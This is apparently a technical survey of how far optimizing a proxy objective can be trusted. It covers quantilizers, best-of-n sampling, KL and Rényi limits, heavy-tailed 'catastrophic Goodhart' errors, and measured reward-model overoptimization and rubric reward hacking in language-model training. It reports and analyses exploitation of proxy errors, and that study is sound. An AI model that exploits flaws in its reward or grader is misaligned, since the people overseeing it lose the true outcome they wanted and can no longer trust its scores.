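A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the trades a human would make. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

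Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be a cost that the proxy ignores and that is never negative. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction the probability p(a)/q and all other actions zero. Its expected cost is therefore

Σ (p(a)/q) c(a), over the top fraction ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a), over all actions

The right side is 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost. The inequality holds because the additional terms on the right can't be negative.

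With q = 0.001, the expected cost is at most 1,000 times the base cost. Suppose one in a million of the human's trades would crash the market. The quantilizer then causes a crash with probability at most one in a thousand, reaching that figure only if all the dangerous trades are in the top thousandth. A crash has 19.9 bits of improbability under the base distribution, and the selection can remove at most log2 1,000 = 9.97 of them.

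This quantilizer's guarantee holds because it makes no action more than 1,000 times as likely as before. Every action it picks also has a tail score of at least 9.97 bits, but that alone wouldn't be enough. A process that always makes the same trade, ranked exactly at the top thousandth, also scores 9.97 bits, and that trade could crash the market.

Among policies with this guarantee, the quantilizer also gets the highest expected proxy score. A policy that keeps the expected cost within 1/q times the base cost for every possible non-negative cost can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because the whole cost might fall on that action. The highest score under this limit comes from starting with the highest-scoring action and giving each action the most probability allowed until none is left, which is what the quantilizer does.

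The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the base distribution imitates the people who wrote the objective. They may forget to penalize some failures, but they are unlikely to forget mistakes they often make themselves.

The cost must also never be negative. If the ignored effects can be good or bad without limit, a small average under the base distribution offers no protection, because large benefits and harms may cancel in that average and the selection might keep only the harms. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. An agent that makes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1 can make some sequences of actions 10^10 times as likely as they are under the base distribution.

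### Best-of-n selection

A common way to optimize a language model's output without retraining is to draw n responses, score them with a proxy and keep the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence of the selected response's distribution from the base distribution depends only on n.

To derive it, replace each response by its percentile u, the share of the base distribution that it beats. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n responses lies below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density is n u^(n−1). This density is also the factor by which selection makes a response at percentile u more likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

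∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln u du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because the integral of n u^(n−1) ln u is −1/n. For n = 16, the result is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, or 2.65 bits. The two distributions rank in the opposite order under Garrabrant's measure.

The average tail score of the same selection is 4.88 bits. In nats, the tail score of a random response follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the waiting time for an alarm that is equally likely to go off at any moment. The best of 16 responses corresponds to the last of 16 such alarms. The first goes off after 1/16 of a unit of time on average, the next after another 1/15, and so on, so the last goes off after

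1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16 = 3.38 nats = 4.88 bits

The next table adds a third measure, the logarithm of the largest factor by which selection makes any response more likely. This factor is n.

| Responses drawn | KL divergence | Log of largest factor | Average tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1 | 2.16 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 4 | 4.88 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 9.97 | 10.80 |

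The tail score measures how rare the result is, while the other two measure how much the selection changed the probabilities. For instance, a response at the 99.9th percentile has a tail score of 9.97 bits. Drawing 16 responses makes such a result only 15.8 times as likely, which is 3.98 bits, and the remaining 6 bits or so are due to luck.

Best-of-n makes any action at most n times as likely, which gives it the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 1/16 both raise any non-negative expected cost at most 16-fold. The quantilizer's average pick ranks higher, at the 96.9th percentile compared with the 94.1st for best-of-16. Its KL divergence is also higher, at exactly 4 bits, because it makes every action it might pick 16 times as likely.

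Researchers long used ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original language model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite. For example, if a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 is better, always selecting 1 gives a KL divergence of only 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats.

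### What a KL limit guarantees

Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually penalize its KL divergence from the original model, in the hope that a model that stays close will not exploit errors in the proxy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows what such a limit implies when the scores under the original model have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the KL divergence is D nats, then

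change in the average score ≤ σ √(2D)

For best-of-16, the ceiling on the gain is 1.92σ. If the scores follow a bell curve exactly, the actual gain is 1.77σ, so the ceiling is fairly tight. No algorithm with the same KL divergence can exceed this ceiling.

The inequality limits losses as well as gains and applies to any quantity with such tails, including the true objective. An optimizer with a KL divergence of 9.97 bits can't lower the average true value by more than 3.7σ, however bad its proxy is. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, the gain in true value differs from the gain in the proxy by at most 1.56ε for best-of-16, and by at most 2ε for any method.

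A KL limit protects much less against rare disasters than a quantilizer with the same number of bits. With a limit of 9.97 bits, an optimizer can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 55 percent, while the quantilizer can raise it only to 0.1 percent. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so it allows one event's probability to grow by a very large factor if the probabilities of other events change little.

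*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple case of this problem. A model produces bad outputs with probability ε, and an automated judge scores them higher than good ones by a margin γ. Training multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(β × score), where β is the optimization pressure, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the judge looks accurate on ordinary outputs. But at β = 6.9, half of the trained model's outputs are bad, even though the model's KL divergence from the original is only 4 bits. At β = 10, 96 percent are bad.

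Having people label the model's ordinary outputs is an inefficient way to find such errors. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad outputs, each label corrects the judge only for the labeled output, and β is 10. With 95 percent probability, at least 72 percent of the trained model's outputs are still bad even after 71,000 labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead label outputs that the model might produce after training, giving extra weight to rare ones. Under their conditions, 1,536 labels are enough to correct every bad output with 95 percent probability.

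Their more general theorem bounds the loss from optimizing a wrong score. The bound is β/2 times the variance of the error among the labeled outputs, times a factor for how well those outputs cover what training might produce. This coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability of being chosen for labeling. The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the largest ratio rather than an average.

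### Heavy-tailed errors

For some proxies, the proxy score can rise without bound under any KL limit above zero. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

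The proof constructs such a policy by making scores above a high threshold t slightly more common. Suppose the base probability of a score above t is 1/t³, which gives an average score of 1.5. The new policy raises this probability to 10/t, so higher thresholds mean rarer but larger scores:

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
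|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.52 bits | 13.3 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.028 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0004 | 26.6 |

As t grows, the gain stays the same while the KL divergence goes to zero. The divergence is roughly the new probability, 10/t, times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has grown, and for a heavy tail this logarithm grows more slowly than t. For a tail that shrinks like e^−t, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the same gain always takes about 10 nats.

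If the true value has light tails, a KL divergence near zero means that the average true value has barely changed. An optimizer can thus get a huge proxy score with almost no gain in true value.

Kwa and colleagues also state a more hopeful result. If the error X and the true value V are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average of V grow without limit. Their printed proof assumes its conclusion, but a direct argument works if the tails are light enough for a best policy to exist at every penalty. With a penalty of weight b, the best policy multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(U/b) = e^(V/b) × e^(X/b). Because V and X are independent, V rises exactly as it would if V itself were the proxy.

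Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast when an optimizer, such as a quantilizer, accepts any outcome with a proxy score above some threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to its base level as the threshold rises, because very high scores nearly always come from extreme errors. Making q smaller then adds bits of optimization but eventually gives no gain over that base level, so Taylor's theorem limits the harm from a quantilizer without ensuring that it is useful.

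The error's independence from the true value matters as well as its light tails. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for true values between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of the highest scores come from this middle range, so the average true value can't keep growing as the score threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the limit is 1, because as the threshold rises, the scores above it come increasingly from true values near 1.

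These theorems prove that bad policies exist but don't establish that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Mixing the highest-scoring one into 1 percent of a language model's outputs would require about 19 bits of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. A bounded proxy rules out the problem entirely, but it can hide real differences when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in financial trading.

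### Stronger limits than KL divergence

Rényi divergences are a family of measures with a parameter called the order. Higher orders give more weight to large increases in probability. Order 1 is KL divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any outcome's probability increases. For a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, every order gives log2(1/q).

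A higher order helps because the order-2 divergence, shown in the last column of the heavy-tail table, rises as the policy relies on rarer scores. A limit on it would therefore exclude the later rows. If a score has a finite standard deviation σ under the base policy, its average can change by at most σ√(2^D − 1) when the order-2 divergence is D bits. In the example, σ is 0.87, so a limit of 10 bits keeps the gain below 28.

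*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees of this kind for tails that shrink like e^(−t^θ). A bell curve has θ = 2, and values of θ below 1 give heavy tails. For best-of-n, the paper bounds the growth in the score by a term of order (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, going from 16 to 256 responses roughly quadruples this term. Heavy tails therefore make best-of-n riskier, but the risk is limited because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely.

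Another approach is to select less strictly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of best-of-n that picks one of the n responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. The paper's bounds and experiments indicate that this reduces the harm from a flawed proxy, especially when the proxy is poor.

It is still unclear how much a KL penalty alone can guarantee for an agent that learns as it acts. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves bounds for proxies with limited errors and light-tailed noise, and lists heavy tails as an open problem.

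### Bits of information about the true objective

Instead of limiting optimization, developers could try to make the proxy more accurate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how accurate it would have to be. The bits in its main theorem measure the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. If a designer specifies the proxy with a fixed-length message, the mutual information is at most the length of that message in bits.

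In the model, a designer chooses the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and maximizes the proxy. Rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reaches it. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, unrelated to which outcomes are attainable.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent that chooses its policy without any information is mostly harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over. An agent that competently maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. The average true reward is therefore higher in the first case, and performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold s somewhere between the two. If the proxy keeps the agent at or above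 s, then

mutual information ≥ (1/a) × D(s‖w)

Here w is the average true reward from maximizing the best arbitrary reward, which they assume isn't negative, plus half its standard deviation. D(s‖w) is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities s and w. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. Attainability, a, is the highest of these averages.

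A special case shows why the required bits multiply. Suppose the outcomes fall randomly into 1/a groups, and the agent can reach only one, which the designer can't identify in advance. The proxy must then rank a good outcome first in nearly every group. The rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another, and the required bits add up across groups.

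If s = 0.5, w = 0.001 and a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

But describing an outcome completely takes many more bits than identifying an acceptable one. In the theorem, D(s‖w) is roughly s × log2(1/w), so with s = 0.5 it reaches a terabyte only if w is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The paper doesn't estimate w for any real system.

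The independence assumption is also very strong, because it means that nothing learned about one outcome applies to similar ones. Häggström criticized a similar assumption about genomes in Dembski's work. A second version of the theorem lets the designer generalize perfectly within known groups of outcomes and replaces *a* with the attainability of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that a group's attainability would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if the agent could reach some group of outcomes half the time, the multiplier would be at most 2.

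The other main result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with limited capabilities. The agent maximizes λ times the proxy minus the KL divergence of its policy from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with at most that much information and a pressure λ above zero at which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't give the value of λ.

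### Optimization without a limit

Cross and colleagues ask which proxies lead to catastrophe in the limit of infinite optimizing power, when the agent ends up in the states that score highest on its proxy. A proxy is fully catastrophic if every optimizer that pursues it drives the true value to its minimum.

In the first model, there are finitely many states with values between 0 and 1, and training ensures that the proxy is wrong about at most a share β of them. If people don't consider any state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can meet this condition whenever β allows even one error. For example, people might value four settings of a railroad junction at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which causes a crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three but gives the crash a value of 1 is catastrophic. If people consider some states perfect and their values take at least three levels, a catastrophic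 proxy must be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one other.

A second model has continuous states and values. Training keeps most of a proxy's errors below a set size and limits the probability of larger ones, but however strict these limits are, some catastrophic proxy satisfies them. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a narrow spike to the true value function at its worst point.

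In a third model, the agent cares about everything people care about but may weigh it differently. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. If the set of possible combinations of attributes is bounded, optimizing a proxy can reduce the true value to η or lower exactly when the true value is η or lower at some combination where no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

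Cross and colleagues note that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Their theorems depend only on the limit, so all of them stay the same if k, their index of optimizing power, is replaced with k² or any other increasing function that starts at zero and grows without bound. Similarly, Kwa's heavy-tail theorem requires only that the KL divergence approach zero, and Goldilocks' Law requires only that the pressure be sufficiently low.

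The exact number of bits matters for quantilizers, Mroueh's ceiling, the Rényi limits, and Marklund's bound on information. For example, suppose a world has a million equally likely states and the proxy ranks the worst one first. In Cross's limit, the agent always ends up in that state. A quantilizer with 10 bits of selection ends up there about once in a thousand tries, and one with 20 bits does so essentially every time.

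## What has been measured in neural networks

The theorems about proxies limit what an optimizer can do with a given number of bits, but they don't determine how many bits real systems use. A limited search found no published calculation of the tail measure, under that name, for an AI system, though one may exist. Researchers have measured several related quantities, each with its own baseline and definition of success.

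### KL divergence and the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how the true value of a language model's responses changes as the model moves away from its starting point. Because human judgments were too expensive, they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true values and called them "gold" scores. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs to serve as proxies. They then optimized a version of GPT-3 for the proxy scores, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

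The baseline is the language model before optimization, and success is a higher gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the average gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, because strong optimization increasingly exploits the proxy's errors. With only two constants, each curve has a fixed shape relative to its own peak:

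| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

For a single method, KL divergence predicts the outcome well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, or 8.5 bits, and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000, or 14.4 bits. The formula's constants change smoothly with the size of the proxy. Their 6-billion-parameter language model gained less than their 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

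Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the falling part of the curves. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, the gold score would rise by a constant share of any rise in the proxy score. That share would be half if the gold score and the noise had equal variances. Such noise makes optimization less efficient but never harmful, so the proxies must also have errors of another kind.

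Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to reach the point where it falls. One reason is that a model can change in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score, such as preferring one synonym to another, and these changes still add to the divergence. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter the scores a great deal while adding little divergence. The two methods look more alike when optimization is measured by the proxy score, though reinforcement learning then reaches a higher peak gold score.

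They also found that a KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked much like early stopping. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

There is a formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, but for a retrained model the exact value is a sum over every text the model could write. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes this calculation as far from straightforward, and in practice researchers estimate the divergence from samples. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they watch it closely during training, partly because a very large value can be a sign of a bug or a broken model.

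More recent experiments show that the result of optimizing a proxy depends on the proxy's quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one language model grades another's answers against a list of criteria. With the weak grader GPT-4o-mini, performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader GPT-OSS-120B, performance was still improving at the end of training. Success therefore can't be predicted from the number of training steps without information about the grader.

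### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data made the proxies more robust, but they found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A designer learns about them from M pairwise comparisons, and each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. If the KL divergence from a policy that ignores rewards is at most K nats, then

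gain in average reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The term with K is Mroueh's upper bound for light-tailed scores. The other term comes from counting the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to the prompt, and the policy has no information about any other answers. The best of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N), so the policy can't gain more than this with N at about 2pM.

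To show how closely a policy can approach the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their complete ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of about e^K of the possible answers and picks the best. When K and p√M are both large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The result resembles a coding limit because it has a converse and a construction that matches it up to a constant factor. However, it assumes independent rewards, and Aouad and colleagues also choose the comparisons and the starting policy for their construction.

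The law implies steeply diminishing returns to data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The law also suggests stopping optimization once KL divergence reaches the second term, which is 13.3 nats with 300,000 comparisons, because further divergence can't raise the ceiling.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. A curve in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96 percent with noisy ones. A curve in ln M did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiments show that the gain grows very slowly with data, but they are only weak evidence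 for the square root over the logarithm. They included no reinforcement learning, and the alternative to best-of-n was to reweight responses already sampled from the original model, so they don't resolve the problem of comparing methods by KL divergence.

### KL divergence and forgetting

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, and KL divergence may also predict how much worse. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that the KL divergence between the original and the retrained model, measured on the new task, determines the degree of forgetting. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions to the new task with low KL divergence, whereas supervised training on example answers can end up arbitrarily far from the original model. This doesn't contradict Gao's finding that reinforcement learning uses a lot of KL divergence, because Gao compared it with best-of-n,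 not with supervised training.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025), by a second group, found a looser relationship. Across all models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and the loss of other abilities was 0.52, so the divergence accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in that loss. The paper puts the original model first in the divergence, as Garrabrant's measure does, while Gao and colleagues put the optimized model first.

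*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a sharper threshold. After fine-tuning on grade-school math problems, models of different sizes lost nearly all their helpfulness at a KL divergence of around 0.3 per token (a word or part of one). If the unit is nats, that is about 30 nats for a response of 100 tokens. Best-of-n would need about 29 trillion draws to reach that, which suggests how much further retraining can move a model than selection can.

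### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

A network starts training with random parameters, so the distribution of these initial values is a natural baseline for training. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the probability that a network drawn from this distribution would behave almost exactly like a given trained network. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimate is one in 10^360,000,000, which is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter.

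The method measures the size of a neighborhood around the trained network:

1. Start from the trained parameters and pick a random direction.
2. Move in that direction until the outputs differ from the trained network's by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat for many directions. In n dimensions, the volume is the volume of a ball of radius 1 times the average of r^n.
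4. To turn volume into probability, weight each point by how likely the initialization is to produce it.

The third step causes most of the error. In a network with 4,810 parameters, the smallest that Scherlis and Belrose tested, increasing r by 1 percent in one direction multiplies that direction's contribution to the average by 6 × 10^20. A few very long directions make up nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost always misses them.

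For example, suppose half of a neighborhood's axes have radius 1 and the other half have radius 10. The neighborhood has the same volume as a ball of radius 3.16, but a typical random direction reaches the edge at a distance of 1.41. The estimate is then about 1.17 bits too high per parameter, or 36 million bits too high for a network the size of Pythia 31M. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often from directions in which the network's behavior changes slowly. They treat higher probability estimates as better because large overestimates of the probability are very unlikely. They don't know how close their best estimates are to the true value.

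The choice of baseline affects the score more than the definition of the neighborhood does. The measured volume grows roughly as the KL cutoff to the power n/2, so a tenfold looser cutoff would lower Pythia's score by about 51 million bits, only 4 percent of the total. For comparison with another baseline, storing every parameter as a 32-bit number takes about 1 billion bits. By this estimate, picking those bits at random would therefore produce exactly the trained network more often than initialization produces anything similar to it.

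This number resembles the tail measure, but it counts networks that behave like the trained one, whereas the tail measure counts networks that do at least as well. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with a penalty that made it fail on certain held-out images. The second had a smaller neighborhood, so it gets a higher score in bits even though it performs worse.

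The estimates track how complex a network's behavior is. The neighborhood shrinks as training proceeds, and its size can reveal poor generalization even on training images where the two classifiers perform equally well. However, the flawed classifier had the smaller neighborhood only after about step 30,000, when its performance on new images began to diverge from the other's. Before that, it had the larger one.

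### Random networks that do at least as well

Other experiments come closer to the tail measure because they rank networks by performance. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) generated many small networks at random and recorded their scores on standard control tasks. Some untrained networks performed well, which shows that a few popular benchmarks are trivial. The share of random networks that match a trained agent would give the agent's tail score. But a sample of 10,000 networks can measure scores only up to about 13 bits, which is far too few for most modern systems.

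In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a method from physics to sample much rarer networks. They studied image classifiers whose parameters can only be +1 or −1. A random walk flips a few parameters at a time and increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited. How strongly the walk must avoid each combination to visit them all equally often shows how common that combination is. Some runs took over 600 hours.

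They wanted to know whether networks generalize well because of gradient descent, the standard training method, or because most networks that fit the training data generalize well anyway. For their basic model and a dataset of handwritten digits, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Typical random network that fits them all | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
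| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap generally shrinks with more data, but for a deeper model it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. The experiment can't express gradient descent's advantage in bits, because the method gives only relative frequencies and the estimates cover a range of about ten percentage points, which usually excludes the accuracy that gradient descent reached.

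Pakman and colleagues also describe a link between random draws and generalization, which two 2024 papers had worked out. Suppose a random network computes the correct function with probability p. Someone draws networks until one fits m training examples. A network with an error rate above ε fits them all with probability at most e^(−εm), while the chance that any one draw fits them is at least p. Therefore

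chance of accepting a network with error above ε ≤ e^(−εm) / p

The number of examples needed grows with −log p, the tail score for drawing the correct function. At a score of 20 bits, 338 examples are enough to be 95 percent sure of an error rate below 5 percent, and each additional bit requires about 14 more. This gives the score a use beyond restating its definition, but fewer examples may be enough, and the bound applies to random guessing rather than gradient descent.

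A third baseline starts from a model that already works. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add small random changes to a pretrained language model's parameters and measure

δ(m) = the probability that the changed model scores at least m higher on a task

The quantity −log2 δ(m) is the tail measure, although Gan and Isola don't call it that. A five-point improvement scores 10 bits if one random change in 1,000 achieves it, and 3.3 bits if one in ten does. They found that δ rises with model size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The same improvement therefore takes fewer bits in a larger model, because pretraining has already done more of the optimization.

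A training method based on this makes random changes to a model, keeps the best resulting models and has them vote on each answer. With 50 models voting, it mostly matched or beat standard methods given the same amount of training computation. The top 50 of 5,000 random changes have tail scores of at least 6.6 bits on the examples used to select them, so a surprisingly small amount of selection can compete with hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

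It is less clear what the random changes improve. Gan and Isola attribute part of the gain to better formatting of answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) obtained similar gains without changing the model's parameters, by adding random biases to the scores it assigns to tokens. Useful skills may still exist near the pretrained parameters, but these results make the gains weaker evidence for them.

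*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) chooses the best 20 of 300 random changes on one set of questions and tests them on another to guard against lucky selection. It found real improvements on grade-school math problems in 12 of 18 models, but none in any model for three other behaviors.

### Goal-directedness and power

MacDermott and colleagues tested their prediction-based measure of goal-directedness on simple policies on a grid, not on trained neural networks. The agent walks toward a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. Its score fell toward zero as they made its moves more random. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because more policies then do well by accident. The tail measure also falls when more policies do well by accident.

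When they instead searched for the goal that best explained the agent's behavior, the score stayed high for the larger goals. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it behaved as if its goal included only those squares.

Predictability is different from power. The highest possible score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. An agent that makes 100 correct left-or-right turns to reach a piece of cheese can score 100 bits, while an engineer who correctly decides whether to launch a rocket can score at most 1 bit.

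Empowerment measures an agent's influence without reference to any goal. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can convey to later states of the world, much like Wentworth's bits of optimization. A technician who can switch ten lights on or off can produce 1,024 patterns, so her empowerment is 10 bits. If she presses the switches at random, her goal-directedness is zero, but her empowerment is still 10 bits. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a way to estimate empowerment from records of what language model agents did.

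Applying MacDermott's measure to a language model raises further problems. A system that always responds in the same way looks fully directed toward producing its own responses, so scoring a language model by the text it writes would reveal little. The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be infeasible for large systems. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one early choice that leads them into different situations.

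Later tests on language models use other definitions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities on tasks that require several of them. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The score separates motivation from ability, so a weak model that does everything it can would score higher than a strong one that does not. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored below 1.

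Without such a correction, it is unclear whether an agent that fails consistently lacks the goal or just the ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. The study therefore changes the environment while keeping the difficulty the same, and looks for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity. Its agent handled these changes well, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it.

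*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from either behavior or internal activity, because both approaches depend on assumptions about what counts as a goal. This is a fair objection to a single universal score, but a weaker one to a comparison in which the researcher states the goal and the alternatives in advance, as MacDermott and colleagues do.

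### What evaluators use instead

People who compare AI systems mostly rely on test results. A benchmark index combines scores from many tests into one scale. The evaluation group METR estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length here means how long the task takes skilled people. Neither measure requires a baseline without optimization or is expressed in bits.

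Time horizons also put two examples from the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a string of alternating bits and a pleasant song, in the order that most people would expect. The scale is based on human working time, and a programmer can produce the string in under a minute, while the song may take days.

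## What has been measured in molecules and evolving populations

Random sampling can measure tail scores of only about 13 bits in neural networks, because each network takes time to test. Chemists can test trillions of molecules in one tube, so they have measured scores almost three times as high.

### Functional information

In 2003, the biochemist Jack Szostak proposed a measure of how rarely a random sequence does a job well, which he called functional information. The mineralogist Robert Hazen, Szostak and two colleagues extended it in 2007 to any system with many possible configurations. For a degree of function E, it is

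I(E) = −log2 F(E)

where F(E) is the share of all configurations that perform at least as well as E. This is the tail measure with a uniform baseline and a ranking by performance. The function can be almost anything. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) suggests ranking enzymes by how much they speed up a reaction, and sand dunes by the smallest disturbance that would destroy them.

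RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 chains of length ten. Suppose a chemist tests them all for how tightly they bind some target:

| Binding strength | Chains that bind at least this tightly | Functional information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| 10 | 32 | 15 bits |
| 100 | 1 | 20 bits |

In this invented example, each tenfold gain in binding takes 5 more bits.

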